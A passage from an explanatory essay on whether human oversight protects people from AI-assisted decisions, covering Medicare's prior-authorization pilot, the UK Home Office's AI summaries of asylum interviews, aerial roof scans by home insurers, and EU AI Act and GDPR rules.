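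Some patients couldn't easily have contested a decision because letters were late, missing or incomplete. Hanson describes letters in which CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were still awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit for an initial decision was three days. The Arizona contractor had sent no letters, and doctors in Washington complained of blank or incomplete letters. The Arizona company said its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, writes that records released to the EFF show widespread delays and reports of patient harm. The letters Hanson examined do not establish that patients lost care they needed.

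Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota measured the pilot's overall effect by comparing the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients received epidural steroid injections for back pain 15% less often than expected, and the other targeted services nearly 20% less often, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap was widest in the first three months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, notes that use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop. The data include patients who aren't on Medicare, so the drop among patients the rules cover may be larger.

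Nobody knows yet whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Care may also have fallen partly because some doctors stopped requesting it. A rule about refusals can't protect those doctors' patients, because there is no request for a clinician to review.

Independent appeals help patients who reach them. In New York, outside reviewers overturned between 43% and 85% of the refusals that patients appealed to them, depending on the insurer, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*. These rates can't be applied to all refusals, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal and reviewers may see information that the insurer didn't have.

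### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office uses AI to summarise asylum interviews for the caseworkers who decide the claims. A transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The department tested the tool in 2024 and reported the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

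Specialists read every summary before the caseworkers saw it, and removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete. A later check of a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups. The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected decision quality, but because specialists had already removed the worst summaries, the result doesn't show what happens when a caseworker receives a bad one. The department also warned that the pilot was small and relied on self-reported data.

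All caseworkers got the tool in April 2026, with no specialist reading each summary first. Between then and July, specialists checked 203 summaries, and 22% failed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. In a second review of 56 doubtful summaries, 30 failed, or 15% of the original sample. If the sample was random, the true failure rate by that second count could be about 11% to 20%. The specialists may also have applied a different standard from the pilot's, so the rise from the pilot's 9% is uncertain.

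The true share of bad summaries could also be higher. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that specialists score whether a summary left out the most important facts, but a poor score on this can't make it fail. A summary can omit an episode of torture and still pass if it is consistent and helps the caseworker get an overview. The inbox the department opened for reporting bad summaries received seven reports in four months. The Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, estimates that the department processed about 70,000 cases in that time. If the tool summarised every case and 15% of the summaries were faulty, there would have been roughly 10,000 faulty summaries. Even if it produced only a tenth as many summaries, caseworkers reported very few of the bad ones.

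Ministers reply that a person always decides. In *Asylum*, a parliamentary answer he gave as the responsible minister, Norris (2026) said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved were previously spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This slightly overstates the problem, because a reader who already knows the outline can read the full version faster, and some caseworkers in the pilot said the summary worked as a refresher. But nobody has measured how much of the saving comes from faster reading and how much from skipping text.

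The summaries in the pilot also had no references to the transcript. Caseworkers who doubted a sentence had to search up to 50 pages for its source, and some said the summaries saved them little time as a result. The developers omitted references to keep the pilot simple. Adding them would help caseworkers check the statements in a summary, but not find omissions.

The claimant, who was at the interview, is best placed to notice an omission. Illingworth reports that claimants can correct the interview record but don't see the summary. The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that the Home Office doesn't tell them it used AI. The group wants the department to suspend the tool and commission an independent audit. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, a legal opinion the group commissioned argues that the department may have a heightened duty to investigate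 the tools' performance before using them. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the borders inspector is considering an investigation.

All four grounds apply to an asylum refusal. A wrong refusal can send someone back to torture or death, there is no answer key to check the decision against, the state is accountable for it, and the claimant has a strong interest in contesting it. A summary of the interview is only one step towards the decision, but it can shape what the caseworker looks for in the transcript. Letting the claimant or a lawyer read the summary would take little effort and would add a check by someone who knows what the interview covered.

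### Dropping a home from the air

Home insurers in the United States buy photographs taken from planes, drones and satellites. Software examines them for worn roofs, overhanging branches and clutter, and the insurer may refuse to renew a policy because of what the software finds. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal described a Californian, Cindy Picos, whose insurer dropped her because it concluded from aerial images that her roof had reached the end of its life. The insurer would not let her see the images. An inspector she hired found that the roof should last another ten years, but the insurer refused to reconsider.

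A roof's condition is fairly definite, and an inspector with a ladder can check it, so a responsible person is needed mostly because the owner has an interest in contesting the decision. If 5% of homes had failing roofs, software with the error rates of the earlier damaged-roof example would flag slightly more sound roofs than failing ones, and an insurer that dropped every flagged home would be wrong more than half the time. By inspecting each flagged home first, the insurer could avoid most of these mistakes while visiting only about 9% of the homes it covers.

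American states regulate insurance separately. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the regulators' joint body, issued a model bulletin on AI in December 2023 that each state can choose to adopt. States that adopt it expect insurers to have a written programme for governing AI that affects consumers, to test their systems, to supervise outside suppliers and to be ready to show regulators their records. They also expect insurers to have a process for telling consumers that they use AI. The bulletin doesn't specifically entitle a homeowner to see the photograph or to have an inspection before losing a policy, the two things that would have helped Picos most.

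### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, including some used in asylum, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

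These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope reports that they will now apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028, to systems built into products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms the delay for many high-risk systems.

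Many first-pass workflows may fall outside them even then. The list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not in home insurance. It also includes AI that helps judges, but not AI that sorts a party's documents. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a decision, unless they profile people. A company selling a tool that summarises asylum interviews might claim this exemption because an official reads the summary before deciding.

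The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies and requires closer scrutiny of what the human does. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023, the Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The company argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decision.

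The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in people's protection, because only SCHUFA could explain the score but the bank had made the decision. Where the GDPR permits such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person has a right to human intervention and to contest the decision.

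An organisation therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The court did not specify how much reliance counts as strong. Reviewers who overturn 58% of the software's proposed refusals are plainly not drawing strongly on it. An overturn rate of one in a thousand doesn't by itself show whether the software is excellent or the reviewers have stopped checking. The ruling also concerned a numerical score. A summary that leads an official towards a conclusion may have a similar influence, but the court has not said that the same rule applies. The court's rulings since Brexit don't bind British courts.

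### Does required oversight protect anyone?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people for tasks that research suggests they can't do reliably, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. If so, requiring human oversight makes a bad system look safe enough to use. It also lets the agency that bought the system and the company that built it blame the employee who approved the output when something goes wrong.

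Several of the cases fit this argument. When asked about faulty summaries, the Home Office says that caseworkers make the decisions. At Cigna, a doctor's signature turned a software match into a medical decision. A frontline reviewer who must clear hundreds of files a day has little control over the result but may still have to answer for it.

The best reply is that these duties failed because they were vague, and that duties can be made specific. A rule could set a minimum review time per refusal and require the software to log the time spent, which would have exposed a 1.2-second average immediately. It could require every claim in a summary to link to its source passage. It could protect a reviewer's power to overrule the AI by forbidding pay that rises with refusals. It could also require an organisation to test its reviewers, for instance on real errors from earlier audits, and publish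 the share they catch. The Texas figures show that people with medical training and the authority to approve requests can reverse a large share of a first pass's refusals.

Green would accept much of this. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its planned oversight works, before the public can review and approve the plan. But without that evidence, Green would keep the system out of use, whereas defenders of oversight tend to let it run while the agency improves its review. Green's position is stronger for asylum refusals, where a mistake made in the meantime may be irreversible, than for sorting emails in a commercial lawsuit.

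The Home Office could test caseworkers by planting errors in summaries of old cases and measuring how often they notice that a summary contradicts the transcript, but it has no comparable way to test whether they judge a claimant's credibility correctly. Claimants would still depend on written reasons and an effective appeal. Specific duties also take time, which may remove the reason for using the AI. If a caseworker needs more than 23 extra minutes to check a summary against the interview, reading the transcript without the summary would be quicker.
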